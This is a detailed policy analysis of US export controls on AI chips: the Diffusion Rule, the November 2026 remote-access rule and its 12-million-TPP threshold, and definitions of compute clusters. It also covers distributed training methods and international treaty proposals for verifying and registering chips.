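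The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy chips fairly freely. BIS would normally refuse sales to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, which include China. Every other country, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Singapore, was subject to quotas. This table converts the main limits, using a TPP of 15,832 for an H100 and about 40,000 for a GB200 accelerator:

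| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | GB200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 19,750 |
| Each small recipient, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 670 |
| Certification line | 253 million | 16,000 | 6,300 |

The TPP figures look arbitrary, but BIS probably started with round numbers of H100s, such as 50,000 and 16,000, and converted them.

A recipient that bought no more than 26.9 million TPP of chips a year did not need a licence, and its chips did not count towards the country's quota. At $35,000 per H100, that limit allowed about $60 million of chips a year, which is plenty for a university or an ordinary company.

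Large cloud companies could build beyond the country quotas if BIS approved them as "validated end users", but an approved company based in an allied country could install no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group. Computing power here meant the total TPP of the 3A090.a chips the company owned. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 of them in quota countries, five times one country's quota, but a separate 7 per cent limit would have allowed only 70,000 in any single country.

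The percentage limits would have risen as the company bought more chips. The country quota was a fixed amount of TPP, so it would have covered fewer chips as chips got faster.

### Industry's objections and the end of the rule

Chip makers and cloud companies criticised the rule immediately. NVIDIA argued that it restricted technology already common in gaming computers and would weaken American companies without improving security. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from industry. Microsoft accepted security conditions for data centres but warned that customers in quota countries would worry about their supply of American chips and turn to China.

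The worry about supply was reasonable for very large projects. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 accelerators, four times the number of H100s that a quota country could have bought in three years without using approved operators. Small buyers had much less reason to worry because of the annual allowance.

The quotas also caused diplomatic trouble because they treated European Union members differently, placing France and Germany in the allied group but leaving out Poland and Portugal.

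BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure during those 18 months whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

Since 2022, BIS's rules had covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this coverage to chips going anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that extension. Without it, BIS would find it hard to control an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships to a data centre in Malaysia.

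### Why renting a chip was not an export

A Chinese company can train a model by renting 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The chips stay in the data centre, and the provider gives the customer no controlled technology.

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS also considered that letting foreign users run a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

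According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, even if the buyer itself is somewhere else. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore could not buy an H100 unless someone got a licence, but it could rent thousands of them from a local data centre without one.

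BIS had some power over rentals through its "catch-all" controls, which apply to any item if the exporter knows of certain dangerous uses. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that giving customers access to advanced chips could require a licence if they would train AI models that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and similar countries. Cloud providers rarely know that a customer plans such a use, so the guidance was more useful as a warning than as a limit on ordinary rentals.

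Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. IAPS, a think tank that supports the idea, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

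### What the November 2026 rule requires

The administration acted before the Senate did. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H100s.

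The rule's licence requirement still applies to the movement or use of the chips, and BIS has not declared that a cloud service is itself an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which fairly summarises its effect but not how it works. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule leaves the 2009 position partly intact but narrows it considerably.

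Section 744.24 does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Moving a chip from one American data centre to another is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as one on overseas data centres. To rent the same chips in Malaysia, the company would need a provider with a licence. The Remote Access Security Act could cover both cases, because it concerns remote access to the chips.

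The control covers all processors in 3A090, including the weaker ones in paragraph b, and servers in 4A090 and the related ".z" entries. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also does not cover chips outside 3A090, so on a plain reading a data centre with only H20s could rent out any number of them under this section.

The licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is separate, and depends on where the chips are going. Some examples show how the two requirements interact:

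| Data centre | Customers | Licence for the country | Licence for remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian only | Yes | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian only | No, if the exporter files reports | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese, using 2,000 H100s | No, if the exporter files reports | Yes |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | Chinese, using 2,000 H100s | No | Yes |

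BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, so it has not banned these services. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

The rule uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is a chip of the kind that BIS already controlled as an AI chip. The definition doesn't require proof that the chip could run a superintelligent system.

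BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

### Whose use counts towards 12 million TPP

The threshold applies only to the computing power a data centre provides to the listed companies. A site with 100,000 H100s would need no remote-access licence if Chinese customers used only 500 of them, while a site with 800 would need one if it rented them all to a Chinese company.

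For a single customer with its own chips, the sum is straightforward:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

A data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. For GB200 accelerators the threshold is 300, so a provider could rent out four racks of 72 but not five. The B300, a newer NVIDIA chip, has a TPP of roughly 54,000 because it is especially fast at 4-bit operations, so about 222 of them, in 28 servers, are enough to reach the threshold.

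The rule is less clear when a data centre has several customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, each uses 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they use 79 million. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to access at a data centre, which suggests adding the customers' computing power together, as a cautious provider would.

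Shared chips complicate the count further. If a provider rents a Chinese customer one of an H100's seven virtual GPUs, it could count a seventh of the chip's TPP, about 2,260, or all 15,832 on the grounds that the customer is using the chip. The proportional count is a much better measure of the computing power the customer can use.

TPP is a rate, so the natural reading is that the rule limits how fast a Chinese company can compute at one site, and only indirectly limits how much it computes in total. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one hour a day can run fewer operations in a year than one that rents 100 continuously, but its peak rate is ten times as high. On this reading, the first customer exceeds the threshold and the second does not.

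A customer who stays within the limit could still train a very good model, but it would take longer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. Those chips have a total of 32 million TPP, almost three times the limit. With 757 H800s, which would stay within the limit, the same training would take about five months instead of two, if the smaller cluster ran equally efficiently. That delay would hurt a company competing at the frontier.

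### "Linked data centers"

BIS applies the threshold across "linked data centers" as well as to each building, because a provider could otherwise easily avoid it by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. In Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, data centres are linked if a network, even a purely digital one, lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one.

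Suppose a provider rents 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 in Malaysia to a Chinese company. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, so neither reaches the licensing threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the provider needs a licence.

This definition is much broader than the one in Executive Order 14110, which covered only machines in a single data centre. The paraphrase includes no maximum distance or minimum network speed, so two sites could count as linked even if their connection were far too slow for training one model across both.

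That breadth is a problem for cloud companies, which routinely copy data between sites and move work to wherever there is spare capacity. A company's entire international network could count as one set of linked data centres under a broad reading. A narrower reading is possible because the paraphrase joins the three functions with "and". A company that copied data between two sites only as a backup, without sharing other resources or balancing work, could argue that the sites were not linked.

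Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would add the sites' computing power together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. Separation would make the count easier to prove but the cloud less efficient, since idle chips in one part could not take on extra work from the other.

The firm suggests that companies comment on issues including the threshold and the method of aggregation. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A minimum network speed would help distinguish sites that can train a model together from sites that merely belong to the same cloud. However, it would also let a provider serve a Chinese company from dozens of separate sites, which don't need a fast connection between them to run a finished model for millions of users.

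The limit already leaves some room for this. If a Chinese company rented 757 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers, it would have more than 15,000 chips, and none of the providers would exceed 12 million TPP. The company could not easily train one large model on them, but it could use them all to answer users' questions.

### How a provider can know a customer's parent

The headquarters test is the one BIS has applied to buyers since 2023, extended to customers who rent. It is simple to apply to a well-known group with headquarters in Beijing, but harder for a start-up that registers in Singapore, keeps most of its engineers in Shanghai and has investors in several countries, because the provider has to decide where the start-up's headquarters really is.

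A company headquartered in Dubai does not necessarily have a Chinese parent just because a Chinese shareholder owns 30 per cent of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. They therefore have to collect more information than the headquarters test seems to need, presumably because ownership details help to reveal front companies.

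The rule also covers indirect access, such as access through a reseller. A provider that rents 2,000 H100s to a broker in a third country therefore has to find out who the broker's customers are, and those customers may have customers of their own.

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A distributor who sells 5,000 accelerators to a new cloud company in Indonesia may not know who will rent them, because the cloud company may not know either. The distributor would be sensible to ask for a business plan and a contractual promise to stay below the computing-power threshold, although the promise is weak evidence unless someone later checks that it was kept.

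### Changes of use and existing services

Most export controls are hard to apply after a product has reached its buyer. Section 744.24 is meant to apply even then, through a technicality in the export regulations, which treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", even if nobody moves the item.

A data centre in Norway might buy 2,000 H100s for European customers without needing a remote-access licence. If it wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company two years later, it would be changing their use and would need a licence first. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence, and Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase. A company that buys used accelerators is therefore bound by the same restriction.

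Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because BIS emphasised its control over the operator's next shipment of chips instead of simply stating that continuing the service would break the law. Losing that shipment is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but a minor one to an operator that has all the chips it wants.

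The 90-day deadline also changes the position BIS took earlier in the year. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed licences to sell to foreign companies with Chinese parents. But according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), "until further notice" the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who were following the regulations to stop using chips they already had.

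How the law applied to earlier rentals is in dispute. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. A provider could cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 to argue that BIS had told the industry for years that such services were lawful. BIS's best reply would be that those opinions concerned the service and did not excuse a false statement about who would use the chips, or a sale that needed a licence for another reason.

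### The exemption for recommender systems

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded them because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption protects a large and fairly harmless business. Chinese shopping and video apps have many users abroad, and their operators want servers near those users. Denying these operators chips would cost American suppliers money and do little to slow military AI.

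But use of the exemption is hard to verify. The same H100 can recommend videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and its use can't be determined from its data sheet. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models. A provider that rents it 10,000 accelerators may be able to see only that they are in use. To rely on the exemption safely, the provider would need a clear promise about how the chips will be used and a way to check it, such as access to records of the programs that run on them.

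Developers increasingly build recommender systems with the same basic design as language models, so a definition based on what the system does for customers can distinguish the two better than one based on the model's design. Companies still need to know how to classify a model that both recommends products and answers general questions.

### Why the line is so far below the cluster threshold

At 8 bits, the remote-access line is one sixty-seventh of the 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110:

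12,000,000 TPP ÷ 8 = 1,500,000 trillion operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^18

If both were measured at 16 bits, the line would be about 1/133 of the threshold, because the order's threshold did not adjust for bit length and TPP does. This table puts the limits side by side:

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, at 8 bits | 800 million | 50,500 | Chips in one cluster |
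| Diffusion Rule, country quota | 790 million | 49,900 | Chips shipped to a country over three years |
| Diffusion Rule, small recipient | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Chips shipped to one recipient |
| 2026 remote-access rule | 12 million | 758 | Computing power provided to D:5 and Macau companies |

The first two figures are almost the same, so a country that used its entire quota on one site could have built a cluster just below the size an American owner would have had to report.

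The remote-access threshold is much lower mainly because it has a different purpose. The 2023 order was meant to help the government identify sites that could train a model using 10^26 operations in about a month. Only a few companies owned such sites, and a lower threshold would have produced many reports about clusters of little interest. 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed would take more than five years to do the same training.

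In 2026 BIS wanted to deny computing power to particular companies. It wrote that the rule covers amounts of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and developers can also use a few hundred chips to run experiments or adapt a model that someone else trained. A high threshold would not have covered most of these uses.

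Setting a threshold too low under the 2023 order would have meant extra paperwork for American companies. Under the 2026 rule, a low threshold affects only data centres with customers from Macau and the D:5 countries, though every provider has to check whether it has any. BIS evidently thought that burden acceptable.

The exact figure of 12 million is harder to justify. BIS had earlier let a small recipient in a quota country buy more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence, but that allowance was never for Chinese companies. The threshold is also about half the computing power of the 1,495 H100s needed to meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Like the old quotas, it is fixed in TPP, so it will take fewer chips of each new generation to bring a rental under the rule. That suits a policy of limiting Chinese companies to a certain amount of computing power.

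### Early effects on the cloud market

Early reports suggest that the rule disrupted a large business. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays CNBC's finding that, a week after the rule took effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centres were trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had dipped. NVIDIA had reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia.

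Jack Duhamel, president of the resale marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule, and one seller had given GPU Mart that reason. Duhamel's company benefits from attention to resales, but another person gave CNBC the same explanation. The reports are good evidence that some deals collapsed, but they don't show how long prices will stay lower, especially since NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected demand to remain far above supply.

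AIAIAI.FYI reports a larger estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. A delayed contract may still go ahead once the provider has a licence or finds another customer, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. The limit encourages this because it applies to the total computing power at one site or across linked sites. Training needs many chips that communicate constantly, so it is hard to do without exceeding 12 million TPP. Running a model is easier to keep under the limit because a developer can split the work among independent groups of a few hundred chips.

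Training in China requires chips in China, and the rule may increase the reward for smuggling them there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. At 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, that would be enough power for about 1.2 million H100s. The number would be lower for newer chips, which use more power each, or if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. Even half that number would be several times the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Stan reports that B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen after the rule took effect.

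## When separate machines count as one cluster

Suppose a developer trains one model on 60,000 H100s, with 20,000 in each of three cities. It rents two of the sites from one cloud company and the third from another. The chips form three clusters if a regulator groups them by building, two if it groups them by owner, and one if it groups them by training run. If companies had to report clusters of more than 50,000 H100s, these chips would be reported only if the regulator grouped them by training run.

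US rules have used several of these approaches. Executive Order 14110 covered only machines in a single data centre, while the remote-access rule of November 2026 also covers "linked data centers". The choice matters because large developers already train individual models across several sites.

### Six tests for joining machines

| Test | Machines it joins | Machines it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same volume | Densely packed racks in one hall | Racks in distant halls, even if they train one model |
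| Same building | Everything under one roof, including unrelated customers' machines | Other buildings that work on the same model |
| Network speed | Machines that can exchange data quickly | Sites that train together over slow links |
| Shared workload | Machines working on one task, at any distance | Machines that could work together but have not yet done so |
| Common owner | One company's machines, at any distance | Machines that a developer rents from several owners |
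| Common customer | Machines that one customer rents, at any distance | Machines the customer owns, and those it rents elsewhere if nobody combines the records |

An inspector can check the first three on site, before anyone trains a model. The shared-workload test is closest to what regulators care about, but the evidence for it is mostly in the operator's own records. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, the operators were cooperating, and the software is less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers, the case where a regulator would need it most.

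Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for them to total those hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. But each provider has only its own records. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect governments to struggle to detect a training run split among providers unless the providers share information.

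Which machines count as one cluster depends as much on how a rule combines its conditions as on the conditions themselves. Executive Order 14110 joined its conditions with "and", so machines that failed any one of them fell outside the definition. A rule that joined the same conditions with "or" would miss much less, but it would also cover many unrelated machines.

### How companies train one model at several sites

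In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites average their changes so the copies stay identical. For a model with 12 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one exchange is about 192 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second can send that in about two seconds, but a link of 5 gigabits per second takes 38 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

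Companies with fast private networks can use this method over long distances. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra in step across multiple data centres. According to Lockwood, in *multicluster training*, Google grouped the accelerators into "superpods" of 4,096, each holding one copy of the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 accelerators, again in several data centres. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example, though the distances between its sites are not public.

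Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two data centres, about 1,000 kilometres apart, that the company built to work on one training job and connected with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Each site is a single cluster, with connections of 800 gigabits per second between GPUs, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The company chose distant sites because no single place had enough land and power. The need to split training between sites will probably grow. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, about four times what Colossus 2 draws.

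These companies have published little about how much speed they lose. Google reported that its largest Gemini job spent 97 per cent of its time on useful training steps, up from 85 per cent in earlier work. But time spent waiting for the network during a step still counts as useful, so the figure mainly shows how well Google handled hardware failures.

These companies would still have to report clusters under a rule that required all the machines to be in one building. At 16 bits, about 40,000 GB200 accelerators reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and Microsoft designed each of its sites for hundreds of thousands, so each site would be reportable on its own. The government would know about the sites but might not learn that they work as one machine. A developer that trained on several medium-sized sites together, each below the threshold, would not have to report any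 of them.

### Training over slow links

Since 2023, researchers have also developed methods that need much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its copy of the model alone for many steps and then sends only the net change. Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips continue to compute. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, used 24 pieces and sent one at each step. For a 12-billion-parameter model, a piece would be about 8 gigabits and take less than two seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second. In their version, a central program combines the changes from whichever sites have sent them, so one failed site doesn't stop the others.

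Three projects show how slow the links between machines can be. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on different continents, using GPUs that synchronised once every 38 minutes. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest model of the three. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a run across four regions of the United States.

| Project | Parameters | Link | Reported result |
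|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Ordinary internet | Below similar-sized models on benchmarks |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second | "Negligible" harm to training; 357 times faster than the usual method |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than the usual method |

The speed comparisons use the usual method as their baseline, and that method performs very badly on a slow link. Being 357 times faster than it therefore doesn't show how much time a developer would lose compared with training at one site.

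The evidence on quality is better. Douillard reports that models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found comparable results for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, with the chips divided into eight independent groups. Acker, Becker and colleagues had warned in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) that researchers rarely tested such models after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Douillard, Rush and colleagues have since reported no harm to fine-tuning, but only for fairly small models.

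Microsoft says today's largest training jobs involve trillions of parameters, at least ten times as many as the DiLoCoX model has. So there is good evidence that developers train frontier models at several sites over fast links and that smaller models can be trained over slow links, but nobody has publicly shown a frontier model trained over slow links.

### The trouble with a network-speed condition

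The executive order required a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising the threshold to 300 in 2024. Long-distance links can exceed both figures. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 kilometres of standard fibre, and the results imply that a single wavelength of light can carry about 830 gigabits per second. A cable carries many wavelengths. Without a requirement that the machines share a building, a rule could therefore count two sites as far apart as Microsoft's as one cluster, if its wording covered long-distance links.

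Slow links are the main difficulty, because machines can work together over connections below the order's and BIS's thresholds. The four regions in Google's experiment had at most 5 gigabits per second, a twentieth of the order's figure. In a simulation of eight data centres, Douillard's team needed 0.84 gigabits per second with the new method. The usual method needed 198, which is still below BIS's proposed threshold.

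A regulator could lower the threshold to 1 gigabit per second, but many offices and homes have connections that fast, so the rule would count machines with unrelated owners as one cluster. No single speed separates sites that can train together from sites that just use the internet, and the gap between the speeds they need could narrow further. On a toy model, Reddy found that sites could send 5 bits per value instead of 16 and miss 2 per cent of exchanges with little harm.

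Some researchers would instead cap network speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could then answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports this proposal with simple experiments, and identifies improvements in training methods that need little communication as the main threat to it. A cap can be set far below ordinary internet speeds, so it should remain useful longer than a threshold of 100 gigabits per second. However, someone has to inspect the equipment to make sure the cap stays in place.

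### The 16-chip limit in a draft treaty

The strictest detailed definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22.

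The draft's unit is the "covered chip cluster". In the November 2025 wording, this meant "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The total bandwidth between separate servers is greater than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

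The draft therefore uses three of the six tests and joins them with "or". Three H100 servers of eight chips each, in the same building, are a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. Two such servers are exactly at the limit, not above it. Read literally, the words "any set of AI chips" would cover 17 H100s in 17 cities, because a set needs no connection, and would make the three conditions unnecessary. The drafters' examples suggest they didn't intend this.

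Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match their limits on training. Running at 8 bits and half of peak speed, an unmonitored owner's 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which training is banned. The choice of 16 depends entirely on those low limits. The same chips would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills.

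The drafters set the bandwidth figure at 25 gigabits per second because almost no connection outside data centres is that fast. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged that many small groups of chips, each under the limit, might train a model together over ordinary connections. The shared-workload condition already prohibited this, but inspectors would have struggled to prove that any one group was working with others.

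MIRI responded by adding a memory limit, so a cluster is now also covered if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the memory of 16 H100s. The change has a large effect on chips with plenty of memory but little arithmetic speed, such as the H20. About 106 H20s fit under the computing limit, but 14, with 96 gigabytes each, exceed the memory limit. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret training network and require five times as many sites. Those estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales.

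### What owners would have to do

Owners of covered clusters could keep their chips, but the chips would have to be in facilities that their government had declared to an international body. Governments would have 120 days to find the clusters, move them if necessary and register them. The other main duties are:

- The register must list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments must update it at least every 90 days.
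- The international body must receive 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and approve it in advance.
- Inspectors must have continuous access to verify how the chips are used.
- Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

These duties are heavy for a small owner. A university department with three H100 servers might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this tolerable because many people already rent computing power from the cloud, and because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend.

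The limit could also affect people who own much cheaper hardware than H100s. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and may include other hardware that owners can repurpose for AI. The RTX 4090 gaming card has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, so 48 of them exceed the limit. At the launch price of $1,599 each, they would have cost about $77,000. An animation studio or a large gaming café could own that many and have no interest in training AI.

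### How to calculate H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents measure a chip's computing speed relative to that of an H100. The draft treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. The two measures give the same result for the H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824, but not for every chip.

This table gives the number of H100-equivalents in two newer NVIDIA accelerators. It uses dense speeds and assumes that the B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13,500 at 4 bits:

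| Basis of comparison | GB200 accelerator | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips at 16 bits | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Both chips at 8 bits | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| TPP | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Each chip at its fastest precision | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The last row compares 4-bit speeds with the H100's 8-bit speed, because the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. This overstates the newer chips' advantage, since a 4-bit operation does less work than an 8-bit one. TPP corrects for this, but the B300 still scores higher on TPP than in the 8-bit comparison, because its designers favoured 4-bit arithmetic.

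A computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow seven B300s if chips are compared by 8-bit speed, four if compared by TPP, and two if compared by fastest speed. The draft adds up the TPP of each chip. Its limits on training runs instead count every operation in full, even if it uses only 8 bits, so a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones.

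Rounding can matter too, because two full H100 servers are exactly at the limit. The draft gives the TPP of 16 H100s as 253,184. Using the chip's more precise speed of 989.4 trillion operations per second gives about 253,286, which is 0.04 per cent over the limit. A real treaty would need to prevent disputes over such small differences.

### Low limits and high limits

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Besides MIRI's draft, two set limits on computing speed: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The numbers of H100s here assume 16-bit arithmetic and would be half as large at 8 bits:

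| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts | Ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | No ban based on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 operations per second (101 H100s) | 10^19 (10,100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 operations per second (1,010 H100s) | 10^20 (101,000 H100s) |

The threshold for oversight differs by a factor of 63. Aguirre would ban clusters at the same computing speed at which Executive Order 14110 only required a report.

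A low limit leaves little computing power outside the rules, but it gives officials many more sites to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these hold ordinary servers, but an inspector can't know in advance which ones do.

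Small sites are also much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can identify most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly from their cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 looks like many other commercial buildings, and one of 100 has no distinctive appearance. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues are similarly unsure about finding sites of 1,000 chips and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Their limit of 16 therefore depends on honest declarations, sales records and whistleblowers.

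High limits are easier to enforce and affect few owners, but better algorithms can make them obsolete. Low-communication training also weakens them, because it lets several smaller sites do the work of a large one. A limit of thousands of H100s seems right for a reporting law meant to tell a government where its largest clusters are. A limit of 16 H100s makes sense only if governments have agreed to ban large training runs and are willing to inspect small owners to enforce the ban.

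### Registering chips instead of clusters

Chip registries avoid some of these problems. A registry records each chip's owner and location, regardless of what the chip connects to. Officials can then add up chips by building, owner or customer, and can later change the test for a cluster without taking a new inventory. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Ansari says the eighth, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, also includes chip registries.

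Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than looking for data centres, because distant sites can act as one, secret sites may be hard to find, and few companies make the chips. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes where a developer can put its chips but doesn't reduce the number it needs.

Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But it could place only 15 per cent of the chips in particular facilities, partly because it looked only for large facilities. A registry would be most useful for locating the rest.

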